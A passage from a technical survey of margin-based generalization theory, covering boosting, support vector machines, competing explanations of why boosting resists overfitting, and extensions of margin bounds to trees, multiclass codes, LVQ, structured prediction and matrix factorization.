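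Now pool the n + m examples and count the subsets of size m for which some vote has no positive margin on the subset and a margin of at least θ on every other example. By the argument with random signs, the family of these subsets has VC dimension at most d′, a constant times d/θ², so it has at most (en/d′)^d′ members, up to constants. There are at least ((n + m)/m)^m subsets of size m in total, so a random split produces one from the family with probability at most about (en/d′)^d′ (ε/2)^m. Dividing by ε^m leaves (en/d′)^d′ / 2^m, which is tiny once m is a few times d′ ln(n/d′). The test error is therefore at most of order (d/(θ²n)) ln(θ²n/d) + ln(1/δ)/n. If some examples have margins below θ, the 2025 bound still has the extra factor.

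### What "tight" means

A bound is tight in this sense if no theorem that uses only n, δ, the margin loss, the threshold and the size of H can improve it by more than a constant factor for every distribution at once. On a given dataset, the true error may be far smaller. In the letter experiment, the theorem of November 2025 requires a threshold above √(e ln|H| / n), which is 1.3 for the boosted trees. No vote margin exceeds 1, so the theorem does not apply, although the trees' test error is only 3.1%. A better proof of the same kind of theorem would not help, and any explanation of the 3.1% has to use some other property of the letters or the trees.

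The lower bounds with the extra logarithm also concern the worst classifier with large margins, which need not be the one that a learning algorithm finds. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, showed that this matters for hyperplanes. The support vector machine without slack, through the origin, satisfies

test error ≤ (648/n) (R²/γ² + ln(1/δ))

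with probability at least 1 − δ, where R is the length of the longest training input. The factor ln(γ²n/R²), unavoidable for hyperplanes in general, is absent.

Their argument leaves out many examples instead of one. They count the sets of q examples in which a support vector machine trained on the rest of the sample would misclassify every example. If R²/γ² never exceeds k, there are at most exp(8k + 2q) such sets, however large the sample size n. Since the total number of sets of size q grows like n^q, a randomly chosen set is very unlikely to be one of them. Unlike the leave-one-out bounds, the result holds for a single sample with high probability.

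For the NIST digits, however, the formula gives a bound of 6.5, which is vacuous. It needs about 3.5 million examples to guarantee an error below 11.2%, the figure that counting support vectors gave for the digit 0. The Rademacher bound needs about 200,000, despite its slower rate.

### Three votes instead of one

Margin bounds also settle how well AdaBoost does in the worst case. If every base classifier has an advantage of at least β, then after ln n/β² rounds every training margin exceeds β/2. Høgsgaard combined this fact with the new bound to show that AdaBoost's test error is at most of order

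(d/(β²n)) ln(β²n/d) + ln(1/δ)/n

Earlier work had constructed a distribution and a base learner for which AdaBoost does that badly, so the rate is exact up to constants.

Other algorithms can do better. In *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, Larsen and Ritzert (2022) proved that the best possible rate for turning a base learner with advantage β into an accurate classifier is d/(β²n) + ln(1/δ)/n, without the logarithm. No algorithm can beat this rate on every problem, even if it knows the distribution of the inputs. Their algorithm reaches it by running a variant of AdaBoost on about n^0.79 overlapping subsamples, or about 1,500 for 10,000 examples, and taking a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Later versions needed only a logarithmic number of runs, then five. Høgsgaard and Larsen reduced the number to three by splitting the sample into three equal parts, running AdaBoost on each,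 and taking a majority vote. This achieves the best rate for the expected test error, though not with high probability.

The majority of the three classifiers is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. Let p be the probability that AdaBoost, trained on a random sample of n examples, misclassifies a particular input. The three samples are independent, so the majority misclassifies that input with probability at most 3p². Group the inputs for which p lies between 2^(−i−1) and 2^(−i), and let P be the group's total probability. Roughly nP training examples fall into the group, and AdaBoost's vote classifies all of them correctly with a margin of at least β/2. Applied to this group alone, the margin bound limits the error rate there to about d/(β²nP) times a logarithm. But the error rate is at least 2^(−i−1), because p is at least that large for every input in the group, so P is at most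 about i·2^i·d/(β²n), ignoring a smaller logarithm.

The group adds at most 3·4^(−i)·P, or about 3i·2^(−i)·d/(β²n), to the error of the majority, and these amounts sum to a constant times d/(β²n) over all groups. For a single vote, the corresponding estimate is 2^(−i)·P, which does not shrink as i grows, so the large groups of inputs that AdaBoost only occasionally gets wrong can add a logarithmic factor to the total. A majority of three nearly eliminates those occasional mistakes.

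The majority's advantage is a guarantee about the worst-case distribution. With d = 10, β = 0.1 and a million examples, the logarithm is 6.9, so the majority could gain at most a factor of 6.9, ignoring constants. Each of its three classifiers also learns from only a third of the data, so a single run of AdaBoost on all the data may be more accurate on an ordinary dataset.

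## What other explanations are there for boosting's resistance to overfitting?

Margin bounds are too loose to be useful for the boosted trees in the letter experiment, so other explanations remain possible. Statisticians have proposed that voting averages out random variation in individual trees, that AdaBoost fits a familiar statistical model, and that deep trees limit the effect of wrong labels to tiny regions.

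### Averaging out variance

In 1998 Breiman argued that boosting, like bagging, works mainly by reducing variance. An algorithm's bias is the error that would remain if it were trained on many independent samples and the resulting classifiers voted, not counting error that no classifier can avoid. Its variance is the extra error a single classifier makes because of chance features of its training sample. Decision trees change a lot from sample to sample, so they have high variance, and voting can cancel much of it.

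Schapire and colleagues tested this account on a problem where variance is nearly the whole error. Each input has seven bits, and each bit independently matches the label with probability 0.9. The base learner picks the one bit that best predicts the labels in its sample. A single bit is wrong 10% of the time and a majority vote of all seven about 0.3%, so variance accounts for about 9.7 points. Bagging should remove most of this variance, but with 500 training examples its error was still 5.6%, while boosting's was 0.6%. Bagging's resamples all come from one sample, in which some bits happen to look slightly better than others, so the base learner keeps choosing those bits. AdaBoost's reweighting makes it try the others.

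Schapire and colleagues also measured bias and variance on "ringnorm", an artificial two-class problem, by training each method 1,000 times on samples of 300 examples.

| Method | Bias | Variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stump | 46.9% | −7.9% | 40.6% |
| Bagged stumps | 46.9% | −7.1% | 41.4% |
| Boosted stumps | 4.1% | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| One C4.5 tree | 2.0% | 15.5% | 19.0% |
| Bagged trees | 1.7% | 6.3% | 9.5% |
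| Boosted trees | 0.7% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

Variance can be negative here because a majority vote over classifiers is sometimes worse than one of them. Boosting stumps removed most of the bias but raised the variance. Under Breiman's definitions the variance also rose, from 6.7% to 8.0%, although nobody checked whether that increase was statistically significant. With full trees, most of the improvement came from lower variance, as Breiman had argued. His account therefore describes boosted trees well but boosted stumps badly. It also gives no guarantee for a single sample, because measuring variance requires many samples.

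### AdaBoost as a logistic model

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani explained boosting through additive modeling and maximum likelihood in *Additive Logistic Regression* (2000). AdaBoost's score f(x) is an additive model, meaning a sum of simple functions. AdaBoost builds it stagewise, adding one function per round without revising the earlier ones, to reduce the exponential loss, which is the average of exp(−y f(x)) over the training examples.

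Suppose an input x has the label +1 with probability p. The expected loss at x is then p·e^(−f) + (1 − p)·e^f, which is smallest when

f(x) = ½ ln(p/(1 − p))

This is half the log-odds, the quantity that logistic regression models. For p = 0.9 it is 1.10. Solving for p turns the score f into the probability estimate 1/(1 + e^(−2f)).

If AdaBoost fits a statistical model, the usual precautions against overfitting should help. Statisticians who took this view recommended stopping early, shrinking each vote weight (typically to a tenth of its value), and using stumps when the true rule is a sum of functions of single measurements. For noisy labels they recommended LogitBoost, which replaces the exponential loss with ln(1 + e^(−2yf)). When y f(x) is −5, the exponential loss is about 148 and the logistic loss is about 10, so a mislabeled example has much less influence on LogitBoost.

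This view does not explain why AdaBoost often works without these precautions. Freund and Schapire pointed this out when the paper appeared, and so did Breiman.

### Experiments against the advice

In *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, Mease and Wyner (2008) tested the advice on simulated data. Each of their 200 training examples had 20 random coordinates between 0 and 1. The correct label depended on whether the first five added up to more than 2.5, and a random 10% of the labels were wrong, so no classifier could have a test error below 10%. AdaBoost with eight-leaf trees reached 24.6% after 1,000 rounds. The table shows how much worse AdaBoost did over 100 repetitions when they followed each piece of advice.

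| Advice | Increase in test error | Repetitions in which the advice did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Use stumps | 3.1 points | 96 |
| Use LogitBoost | 3.1 points | 96 |
| Shrink vote weights to a tenth | 2.1 points | 95 |
| Require at least 15 examples in each leaf | 0.5 points | 67 |

The first result is the most surprising, because the correct rule is a kind that stumps should fit well. When Mease and Wyner removed the noise, stumps did 0.9 points better than the larger trees. Larger trees helped only when some labels were wrong, which is the opposite of what the statistical view suggested.

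Another simulation tested early stopping. AdaBoost boosted 256-leaf trees on 5,000 examples, each labeled −1 with probability 0.8 regardless of its inputs. The test error rose in the first rounds but then fell to 20.0%, the lowest possible value, after 1,000 rounds. Stopping when the error first rose would have resulted in a higher error.

The journal published six replies. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani reran the first simulation and found that stumps with shrinkage beat everything else, and that eight-leaf trees lost their advantage with 2,000 examples. Mease and Wyner answered that with 200 examples, shrunken stumps beat the trees only if boosting stops before about round 600, and that the best stopping time is unknown in practice. Kristin Bennett traced LogitBoost's failure in a similar simulation to its step size, which became too large near round 375. She saw no evidence of overfitting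 if both algorithms stopped at the same accuracy on the training objective.

These replies weaken the case against LogitBoost and shrinkage but don't explain the result for AdaBoost with trees. Friedman and his co-authors wrote that they were "not sure why" it occurred. They suspected that averaging the extra splits in larger trees, which are mostly noise, has an effect like bagging.

### Fitting noise in small regions

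Wyner, Olson and colleagues developed this idea in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015). An interpolating classifier fits every training example, including the mislabeled ones. Fitting a mislabeled example does little harm if it changes the classifier's predictions only in a tiny region around that example. Random forests, Breiman's later method, work this way. They grow many deep trees on random resamples of the training data, consider only a random subset of the measurements at each split, and take a majority vote.

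A two-dimensional example shows how small the regions can be. A square contains 400 points, no two of which share a coordinate, and 80 of them have the wrong label, −1. Trees that split only halfway between neighboring points divide the square into 400 × 400 = 160,000 cells. A classifier that answers −1 only in the 80 cells with wrong labels fits all the data and is wrong on 0.05% of the square.

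A vote over stumps cannot do this, because its score is a function of the first coordinate plus a function of the second. Suppose the score is negative at the mislabeled points (a, b) and (c, d). The scores at (a, d) and (c, b) add up to the same total as the scores at those two points, so at least one of them is also negative. Every pair of mislabeled points therefore makes at least one more cell wrong. With 80 such points, at least 3,240 cells are wrong, or 2% of the square, and this share stays about the same as the sample grows. Deep trees avoid this problem because a leaf can depend on both coordinates.

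The argument shows that deep trees can form such a classifier, but AdaBoost may not find it. On this problem, Wyner and colleagues found that AdaBoost with deep trees was wrong on 13% of the square, compared with 6% for a random forest and 21% for the nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the closest training point. In 20 dimensions, with 5,000 training points and 20% wrong labels, AdaBoost's error on new points fell from 14.3% after nine rounds to 1.75% after 100 and 0.08% after 1,000.

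To explain why later rounds help, Wyner and colleagues split the 1,000 rounds into ten blocks of 100. Each block's vote alone fits every training example, because each block is like a fresh run of AdaBoost from different starting weights. The full classifier averages these ten interpolating classifiers, whose mistakes near the wrong labels partly cancel. Errors cancel better when they are less correlated. In a five-dimensional simulation with real signal, the errors of blocks from a similar split had an average correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.81 for a random forest and 0.92 for bagged trees. Wyner and colleagues saw this on a few datasets but could not say when it holds in general.

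### Wrong labels

Wyner and colleagues tested the account on real data by flipping 5% of the training labels in five datasets and measuring the average rise in test error in percentage points.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbor | Random forest | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 2.71 | 0.30 | 1.63 |
| Breast cancer | 2.29 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Pima | 1.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Haberman | 1.55 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
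| German credit | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

Flipping labels reduced AdaBoost's accuracy less than the nearest-neighbor rule's on every dataset, but a classifier whose error rises only slightly can still be poor. On the Haberman data, AdaBoost's test error was 34.2% with no labels flipped, whereas always predicting the more common class would give an error of about 26%.

Boosting can also overfit badly. In another reply to Mease and Wyner, Peter Bickel and Ya'acov Ritov placed 500 noisily labeled training points on five concentric circles in the plane. AdaBoost with eight-leaf trees did well at first, but its test error began to rise after tens of rounds, and by round 800 AdaBoost was barely better than the nearest-neighbor rule. Adding eight irrelevant coordinates stopped the overfitting. This fits the interpolation account, since deep trees have more ways to isolate a wrong label in higher dimensions.

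When labels are noisy and the base classifiers are simple, margin bounds can limit how many training examples have large margins. Suppose a random 10% of all labels are wrong, in the training data and in new data, so no classifier has a test error below 10%. With a million base classifiers, a million examples, a margin threshold of 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the Rademacher bound adds 2.3 points to the margin loss. At least 7.7% of the training examples must therefore have margins of 0.5 or less, even if AdaBoost classifies all of them correctly.

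In the best case, the vote does not fit the wrong labels and has margins above 0.5 on all the other examples. The bound on its test error is then 12.3%, which implies that it disagrees with the correct rule on at most 2.9% of inputs. But AdaBoost keeps adding weight to examples with small margins, including the mislabeled ones. If raising their margins pushes another 10% of the examples below 0.5, the bound rises to 22.3%. Margin theory therefore predicts that noise is most harmful when the base classifiers are too simple to fit the wrong labels without lowering the other margins.

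Freund and Schapire used this reasoning to explain why stumps overfitted in the noisy simulation and trees did not, arguing that the trees' larger margins can outweigh their greater complexity. Bennett checked the margins in single runs and found that larger trees had larger margins both with and without noise. Stumps were at least as accurate in the simulation without noise, so margins alone did not predict which base classifier would be more accurate.

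For deep trees, the bounds are too loose to limit the error rate. In the simulation with 5,000 examples and no signal, each of the 255 questions in a tree has about 100,000 possible forms, so the logarithm of the number of trees is about 3,000. The Rademacher bound then exceeds 2 at every threshold, although an error rate can't exceed 1. AdaBoost reached the optimal error rate of 20% in this simulation, while a nearest-neighbor rule, which also fits every training example, would be wrong about 32% of the time.

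### Where the explanations conflict

Unlike the other explanations, the additive-model view identifies what AdaBoost minimizes, the exponential loss, and none of these experiments contradicts that. But a low exponential loss guarantees a good fit to the sample, not a low test error. The conflict is over the practical advice, where the best choice varied with the noise, the sample size and the number of dimensions.

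The variance-reduction and local-interpolation explanations are largely compatible. Averaging trees that isolate mislabeled points in different small regions is one way to reduce variance, and Breiman himself suspected that AdaBoost "in its later stages" imitates a random forest. Neither explains why boosting stumps reduces bias on ringnorm, but the additive-model view does, because a sum of many stumps can represent rules that a single stump cannot.

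Deeper trees weaken a margin bound unless their margins are large enough to offset the added complexity, whereas in the interpolation account depth itself helps because it keeps the effect of a wrong label local. The noisy simulations favor the interpolation account, although they can be reconciled with margin theory because the deeper trees also have larger margins.

### Better accuracy with smaller margins

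The additive-model view also led to gradient boosting, in which each new tree outputs real numbers chosen to reduce the remaining loss. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a widely used gradient-boosting program, running both for 200 rounds with trees of the same size. To define margins for real-valued trees, they divided each tree's outputs by the largest absolute value among them and then scaled the vote weights to sum to 1.

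| Dataset (training examples) | Algorithm | Test error | Mean margin θ | 1/θ² | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover (248,000) | AdaBoost | 3.31% | 0.170 | 35 | 34 |
| | LightGBM | 2.91% | 0.028 | 1,276 | 36 |
| Boone (33,000) | AdaBoost | 5.89% | 0.311 | 10 | 9 |
| | LightGBM | 5.52% | 0.082 | 149 | 12 |
| Higgs (1,000,000) | AdaBoost | 27.7% | 0.075 | 179 | 177 |
| | LightGBM | 25.1% | 0.018 | 3,086 | 89 |
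| Diabetes (384) | AdaBoost | 26.8% | 0.148 | 46 | 44 |
| | LightGBM | 26.0% | 0.142 | 50 | 11 |

LightGBM had a smaller mean margin and a lower test error than AdaBoost on every dataset. Tree depth, which Reyzin and Schapire used to defend margin theory against arc-gv, cannot explain this, because LightGBM's trees were on average at least as deep as AdaBoost's. At the mean margins on Forest Cover, the 1/θ² factor in the earlier bounds would be about 37 times as large for LightGBM as for AdaBoost.

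Grønlund and colleagues found the reason in the trees' outputs. After the rescaling, only about one in 5,000 of LightGBM's outputs on Forest Cover was above 0.95 in absolute value, and most were close to zero. Suppose the first tree correctly outputs 1 on an example and every later tree outputs 0, all with the same vote weight. After t rounds the margin is 1/t, even though no tree has voted for the wrong class.

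Their refined bound takes this into account. It has the form of Gao and Zhou's bound, with 1/θ² replaced, up to a constant, by

N = max(V/θ², 1/θ)

Here V measures how far the individual trees' outputs lie from the vote's score, f(x). Each training example has an average squared difference between the trees' outputs and the score, weighted by the trees' vote shares. V is a kind of average of these values that gives more influence to the largest. When every tree outputs +1 or −1, the value for each example is 1 − f(x)², so V stays near 1 unless most margins are large. On Forest Cover, V was 0.97 for AdaBoost and 0.025 for LightGBM.

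The improvement comes from the random committee in the 1998 proof. If most trees' outputs are close to the vote's score, a committee needs fewer members to follow the vote. Suppose 100 trees have equal weight and, on each example, one tree outputs the correct label, +1 or −1, while the other 99 output 0. Every margin is 0.01, so 1/θ² is 10,000, but N is only 100. The lower bounds of the previous section do not rule out this improvement, because they use base classifiers that always answer +1 or −1.

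The last column of the table gives N with the mean margin as the threshold. The large penalty on LightGBM disappears, although N is still slightly higher for LightGBM on Forest Cover and Boone. Grønlund and colleagues compared all thresholds on Forest Cover and found that ranking the two algorithms by N gave much the same result as ranking them by test error. They did not claim that this is the only explanation.

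The refined bound is still too large to be useful. Even if each of the roughly 255 questions in a Forest Cover tree had only 100 possible forms, ln|H| would be about 1,200. With N = 36 and a constant of 1, the bound would be above 2, while the measured test errors are about 3%.

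## How was the margin argument extended to trees, multiclass rules and other models?

The refined bound for LightGBM still applies only to weighted votes. Margin bounds also exist for many classifiers that are neither votes nor hyperplanes, because the only property of the scores that the Rademacher proof uses is how well they can match random signs.

### The recipe

Bartlett and Mendelson stated their margin bound for any class F of real-valued scores. If the sign of the score f(x) is the label and y f(x) is the margin, the proof for votes carries over unchanged. For a threshold θ chosen in advance,

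test error ≤ margin loss at θ + (2/θ) Rad(F) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

To extend the argument to a new model, one picks a real-valued score that determines the label and defines a margin that is positive only when the label is correct. One then limits the size of the scores in some norm, bounds their Rademacher complexity, and divides that bound by the margin. The size limit serves the same purpose as dividing by ‖w‖₂ for hyperplanes.

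For kernel classifiers with weight vectors of length at most B, the main term in Bartlett and Mendelson's bound is proportional to B/(θ√n) times the root mean square length of the training inputs, which replaces the radius R. If 1% of the inputs have length 1 and the rest have length 0.1, the root mean square length is 0.14, while R is 1. The recipe alone was not enough for any of the other models below.

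### Trees with a hyperplane at every node

A decision tree does not have one natural score, since an input passes several tests on its way to a leaf. Bennett, Cristianini and colleagues (2000), in *Enlarging the Margins in Perceptron Decision Trees*, studied trees whose nodes each ask on which side of a hyperplane the input lies. They gave every node its own margin γᵢ, the smallest distance between its hyperplane and a training example that reaches it. If a tree with K nodes classifies all n training examples correctly, then with probability at least 1 − δ

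test error ≤ (130R²/n) ( (1/γ₁² + … + 1/γ_K²) log₂(4en) log₂(4n) + log₂((4n)^(K+1) S/δ) )

where S is the number of tree shapes with K nodes. The proof replaces each hyperplane with a nearby one from a finite cover, as Bartlett's proof does for a single function. The number of possible replacements for the whole tree is the product of the K covering numbers, so their logarithms add up.

For a tree with three nodes, margins of 0.5, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and a million examples, the bound is 0.81. The margins contribute 6,152 to the large parentheses and the remaining term only 94. If one of the three margins shrinks to 0.1, the bound rises to 7.2, even if only a handful of examples reach that node.

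The theorem led to three new algorithms, all built on OC1, an existing program that searches for good hyperplane splits. The simplest, FAT, keeps OC1's tree but replaces each hyperplane with the widest-margin hyperplane that splits the training examples the same way. Comparing FAT with OC1 is a cleaner test of margins than comparing AdaBoost with arc-gv, because the two trees have the same shape and training error.

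FAT had a lower test error than OC1 on nine of ten datasets. The largest gain was on sonar signals, where the error fell from 32.2% to 26.0%. The exception was a breast cancer prognosis dataset, where the error rose from 21.1% to 25.9%. Bennett and colleagues counted differences with p-values of up to 0.22 as significant, a cutoff they chose after seeing a gap in the values. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, five of FAT's nine gains remain significant. The other two algorithms include the margin in the search for splits, and only one of their gains is significant at 0.05.

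The bound gives no useful numbers here. With three nodes and the 187 training examples of the sonar runs, the term that does not involve margins already exceeds 30.

### Trees as votes over leaves

A tree can also be rewritten as a single vote, so the 1998 theorem applies to it. In *Generalization in decision trees and DNF*, Golea, Bartlett and colleagues gave each leaf a voting weight. An input reaches exactly one leaf, so its score is that leaf's weight, with a plus or minus sign for the leaf's label. The margin of a correctly classified training example is the weight of its leaf.

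The leaf weights don't affect any prediction, so Golea and colleagues could choose them in the proof to make the bound small. They set each weight to the share of training examples in the leaf, which gives examples in fuller leaves larger margins.

The theorem needed one extension. A leaf at depth 10 combines ten tests and is more complex than a leaf at depth 2, so the base classifiers come from classes with different VC dimensions. Golea and colleagues showed that the average VC dimension, weighted by the votes, can replace the largest one. For a tree of depth D that makes no training mistakes, the bound is of order

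√( N_eff · d · ln²n · ln D / n )

where d is the VC dimension of the tests at the nodes. N_eff is the effective number of leaves, which for N leaves with shares P₁, …, P_N is

N_eff = N (1 − (P₁ − 1/N)² − … − (P_N − 1/N)²)

The effective number of leaves, N_eff, equals the actual number, N, when the examples are spread evenly across the leaves, and it falls slowly as a few leaves come to hold most of them. In a tree with 100 leaves, two of which each hold 45% of the examples, N_eff is still about 60, although a tree with two leaves would make nearly the same predictions.

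Bartlett and Mendelson improved on this in 2002. For each leaf, their bound adds to the training error either the share of training examples that the leaf classifies correctly or a fixed amount proportional to the depth of the tree and the complexity of its tests, whichever is smaller. The next table compares the two measures for trees with 100 leaves and no training mistakes, assuming the fixed amount is 1%.

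| Training examples in the 100 leaves | N_eff | Sum in Bartlett and Mendelson's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in each leaf | 100 | 1.00 |
| 45% in each of two leaves, 10% spread over the rest | 60 | 0.12 |
| 90% in one leaf, 10% spread over the rest | 20 | 0.11 |

A fixed amount of 1% is optimistic. For trees of depth 10 it takes about a million examples, even if all constants are 1.

These results did not produce a new algorithm, and neither paper tested them on data. They offer a reason why the error of a decision tree does not always rise with its size, an observation that Golea and colleagues cite. The same rewriting works for rules of the form "A and B, or C and D", where an effective number of terms replaces the number of leaves.

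### More than two labels

Schapire and colleagues extended their 1998 proof to votes among q labels, using the margin from the letter experiment, which is the vote for the correct label minus the vote for the most popular wrong one. On a training example, any of the q − 1 wrong labels might do much better in the random committee than in the full vote, so the proof adds up these probabilities. The term 2 exp(−kθ²/8) for a committee of k members becomes q exp(−kθ²/8), and a somewhat larger committee offsets the increase.

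The number of labels therefore affects the bound only through a logarithm. With a million base classifiers, 10,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and every margin above one half, the bound is 0.35 for two labels, 0.42 for 26 and 0.51 for 1,000. For a classifier with a separate score for each of q labels, Bartlett and Mendelson's general bound instead adds up the complexities of the q scores, so it can grow in proportion to q.

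Many algorithms can separate only two classes, so users combine several runs to handle more. Allwein, Schapire and Singer (2000), in *Reducing Multiclass to Binary*, analyzed these combinations together. A code gives each label a row of entries +1, −1 or 0, and each column defines a two-class problem. The learner treats labels with +1 as positive and those with −1 as negative, and ignores those with 0. One-against-all has one column per label, and all-pairs has one per pair of labels.

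To classify a new input, the usual method compares the signs of the classifiers' answers with each row and picks the closest row. Allwein and colleagues proposed using the sizes of the scores as well. For each label, their method adds up the losses that the classifiers would have if that label were correct, using the same loss as in training, and it picks the label with the smallest total. They proved that

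training error ≤ (number of columns / ρ) × (average loss in the two-class problems / loss at score 0)

ρ is the smallest distance between two rows, where opposite entries count as 1 and a pair that includes a 0 counts as ½. If the method picks a wrong label, that label's total loss is no larger than the correct label's. In every column where the two rows have opposite entries, one row's loss is taken at score z and the other's at −z. For a convex loss, these two losses add up to at least twice the loss at 0. The correct label's total is then at least ρ times the loss at 0, so only a limited number of training examples can have such a large total.

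The first factor is q/2 for one-against-all, or 13 for the alphabet, and about 2 for long random codes. For all-pairs it is just below 2, but this doesn't make the bound small, because the average loss includes the ignored examples, each counted as the loss at 0. With 26 letters, each example is used in only 25 of the 325 binary problems, so the bound is at least 1.84. The bound is vacuous for any all-pairs code with five or more labels.

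For AdaBoost, Allwein and colleagues also proved a margin bound on the test error. The margin is half the difference between the score of the correct label and that of the best wrong one. The added term is of order

√( d ln²(ℓn/d) / (θ²n) )

where ℓ is the number of columns and d is the VC dimension of the base classifiers. Again the size of the code appears only in a logarithm. The random committee has to follow the vote in all ℓ columns at once, which multiplies its chance of failure by ℓ.

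The table shows some of their test errors with the new way of picking labels. AdaBoost used stumps, and the support vector machine (SVM) used a polynomial kernel of degree 4.

| Dataset (labels) | Learner | One-against-all | All-pairs | Random ±1 code | Random code with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (26) | AdaBoost | 14.6% | 7.1% | 28.3% | 22.3% |
| Soybean (19) | AdaBoost | 7.2% | 8.8% | 4.8% | 5.6% |
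| Satellite images (6) | SVM | 40.9% | 27.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| Yeast (10) | SVM | 72.9% | 40.9% | 39.7% | 47.2% |

Using the sizes of the scores usually helped, and on the letters it cut the error of one-against-all from 27.7% to 14.6%. The ranking of the codes fits the training-error bound less well. On the letters, the best code was the one with the vacuous bound, and random codes did worse than one-against-all. A random split of the alphabet puts unrelated letters on the same side, which is hard for stumps to learn, and the bound includes this difficulty only through the average loss. With support vector machines, one-against-all was clearly the weakest code, but no other code was best everywhere.

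Platt, Cristianini and Shawe-Taylor, in *Large Margin DAGs for Multiclass Classification*, arranged the all-pairs classifiers in a decision graph. Each comparison eliminates one label, so classifying an input among q labels takes only q − 1 comparisons. Since the nodes are hyperplanes, the analysis resembles the one for perceptron trees.

### Nearest prototypes

Some classifiers store a few labeled points, called prototypes, and give a new input the label of the closest one. Teuvo Kohonen's learning vector quantization (LVQ) trains such prototypes by pulling them towards training examples with the same label and pushing them away from others. *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm*, by Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, gave a margin bound for the method about 20 years after it was introduced.

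The obvious margin is the distance an input can move before its label changes. Crammer and colleagues found it hard to compute and unstable, because a small shift of the prototypes can change it a great deal. They asked instead how far the prototypes can move before the input's label changes. The answer is

margin = ½ (distance to the nearest wrong prototype − distance to the nearest correct prototype)

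An input at distance 2 from a correct prototype and 5 from a wrong one has a margin of 1.5, because both prototypes can move by up to 1.5 before the order of the distances can change. This margin is never larger than the distance the input itself can move before that order changes, and it can be much smaller. With a correct prototype at (0, 0) and a wrong one at (2, 0), the input (0, 10) is 1 unit from the boundary, but its margin is only 0.1.

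Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for p prototypes in N dimensions adds to the margin loss a term of order

√( p · min(N, R²/θ²) / (θ²n) )

As with hyperplanes, the bound remains finite no matter how large N is, but in high dimensions it depends on the fourth power of the margin. With R = 1, θ = 0.25 and one prototype for each of two classes, bringing the full formula's added term down to 0.1 takes more than a billion examples.

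The result mainly justified an existing algorithm, LVQ. When Crammer and colleagues derived a training rule by reducing a loss on the margins step by step, they got nearly the same updates. Their rule moves both the nearest correct prototype and the nearest wrong one, while basic LVQ moves only the nearest prototype of all.

The only experiments were small. On an artificial problem with 800 points, LVQ reduced the margin-based loss by less than 2%. A kernel version improved accuracy when there were few prototypes, but adding prototypes to the ordinary version had the same effect.

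### Labels made of many parts

In handwriting recognition, the label of an image can be a whole word. A five-letter word has 26⁵, or about 11.9 million, possible labels, so computing one score per label is impractical. Reading each letter separately is feasible, but it ignores that some letters rarely follow others.

Taskar, Guestrin and Koller (2003), in *Max-Margin Markov Networks*, scored a word by adding a score for every letter and one for every pair of neighboring letters. They required the correct word to beat every other word by a margin that grows with the number of wrong letters:

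minimize ‖w‖², subject to score of the correct word − score of any other word ≥ number of letters that differ

Slack variables allow exceptions, as in the soft-margin support vector machine. The program has one constraint for each wrong word, but both sides of each constraint are sums over letters and pairs of neighboring letters, so an equivalent program needs variables only for those parts. A five-letter word then needs 5 × 26 + 4 × 26² = 2,834 variables instead of 11.9 million.

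Taskar and colleagues introduced a new algorithm with a new bound on the average fraction of wrong letters. The proof covers the scores of neighboring pairs of letters instead of entire words, so the bound depends only logarithmically on the word length and the size of the alphabet. They reported large gains over earlier methods in recognizing handwriting and in classifying linked web pages.

Even with unlimited data, minimizing a large-margin loss can fail to favor the most likely label when the labels are uncertain. Suppose an image shows an "a" with probability 0.4, and a "d" or an "o" with probability 0.3 each. If the score of "a" is s higher than the other two, with s between 0 and 1, the expected loss is 0.4(1 − s) + 0.6(1 + s) = 1 + 0.2s. This is smallest when the three scores are equal, so minimizing the loss does not favor "a".

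The 2003 bound covers only particular models and counts errors letter by letter. According to *Fine-grained Generalization Analysis of Structured Output Prediction* (2021), a 2016 bound by Corinna Cortes and colleagues covers general models and losses but grows with the square root of the number of classes. The 2021 paper reduces this growth to logarithmic.

### Filling in a matrix

Suppose a shop knows how some customers rated some films, +1 or −1, and wants to predict the missing ratings. A common approach gives every customer and every film a vector and predicts the sign of their scalar product. If the film vectors were fixed, predicting each customer's ratings would be an ordinary linear classification problem, but the algorithm has to learn both sets of vectors.

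The usual way to limit a matrix factorization model is to limit the number of coordinates in its vectors, which limits the rank of the matrix of scores. Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola (2004), in *Maximum-Margin Matrix Factorization*, instead limited the lengths of the vectors, as a support vector machine does. This led to a new algorithm that trains the model by solving a semidefinite program, which is convex.

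A bound follows from the Rademacher bound for votes if every vector has length at most 1. By an inequality of Alexander Grothendieck, each such matrix of scores is at most 1.79 times a weighted average of very simple matrices, which assign +1 or −1 to every customer and every film and multiply the two. With a customers and b films there are 2^(a+b−1) of these, and they play the role of the base classifiers. The main added term is therefore at most

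(2/θ) × 1.79 × √( 2(a + b) ln 2 / n )

where n is the number of known ratings. For 100,000 customers, 10,000 films, 10 million ratings and θ = 0.5, this is 0.88. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 780 million ratings, more than three quarters of the matrix. The bound does show that the number of ratings needed grows with a + b, whereas the number of entries to predict grows with a × b.

The formula limits the length of the longest vector, a measure called the max norm. The trace norm limits the average squared length, which is a weaker restriction. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of ones has a trace norm of 1,000. A matrix of the same size with any pattern of +1s and -1s in a 100 by 100 block, and zeros elsewhere, has a trace norm of at most 1,000. If the ratings are spread evenly, the block holds only 1% of them. But if most ratings come from the 100 most active customers and the 100 best-known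 films, a matrix within the limit can fit any pattern in those ratings, so a good fit would not show that anything had been learned. Bounds for the trace norm therefore assume that the known entries are a uniform sample, while bounds for the max norm hold for any distribution of entries.

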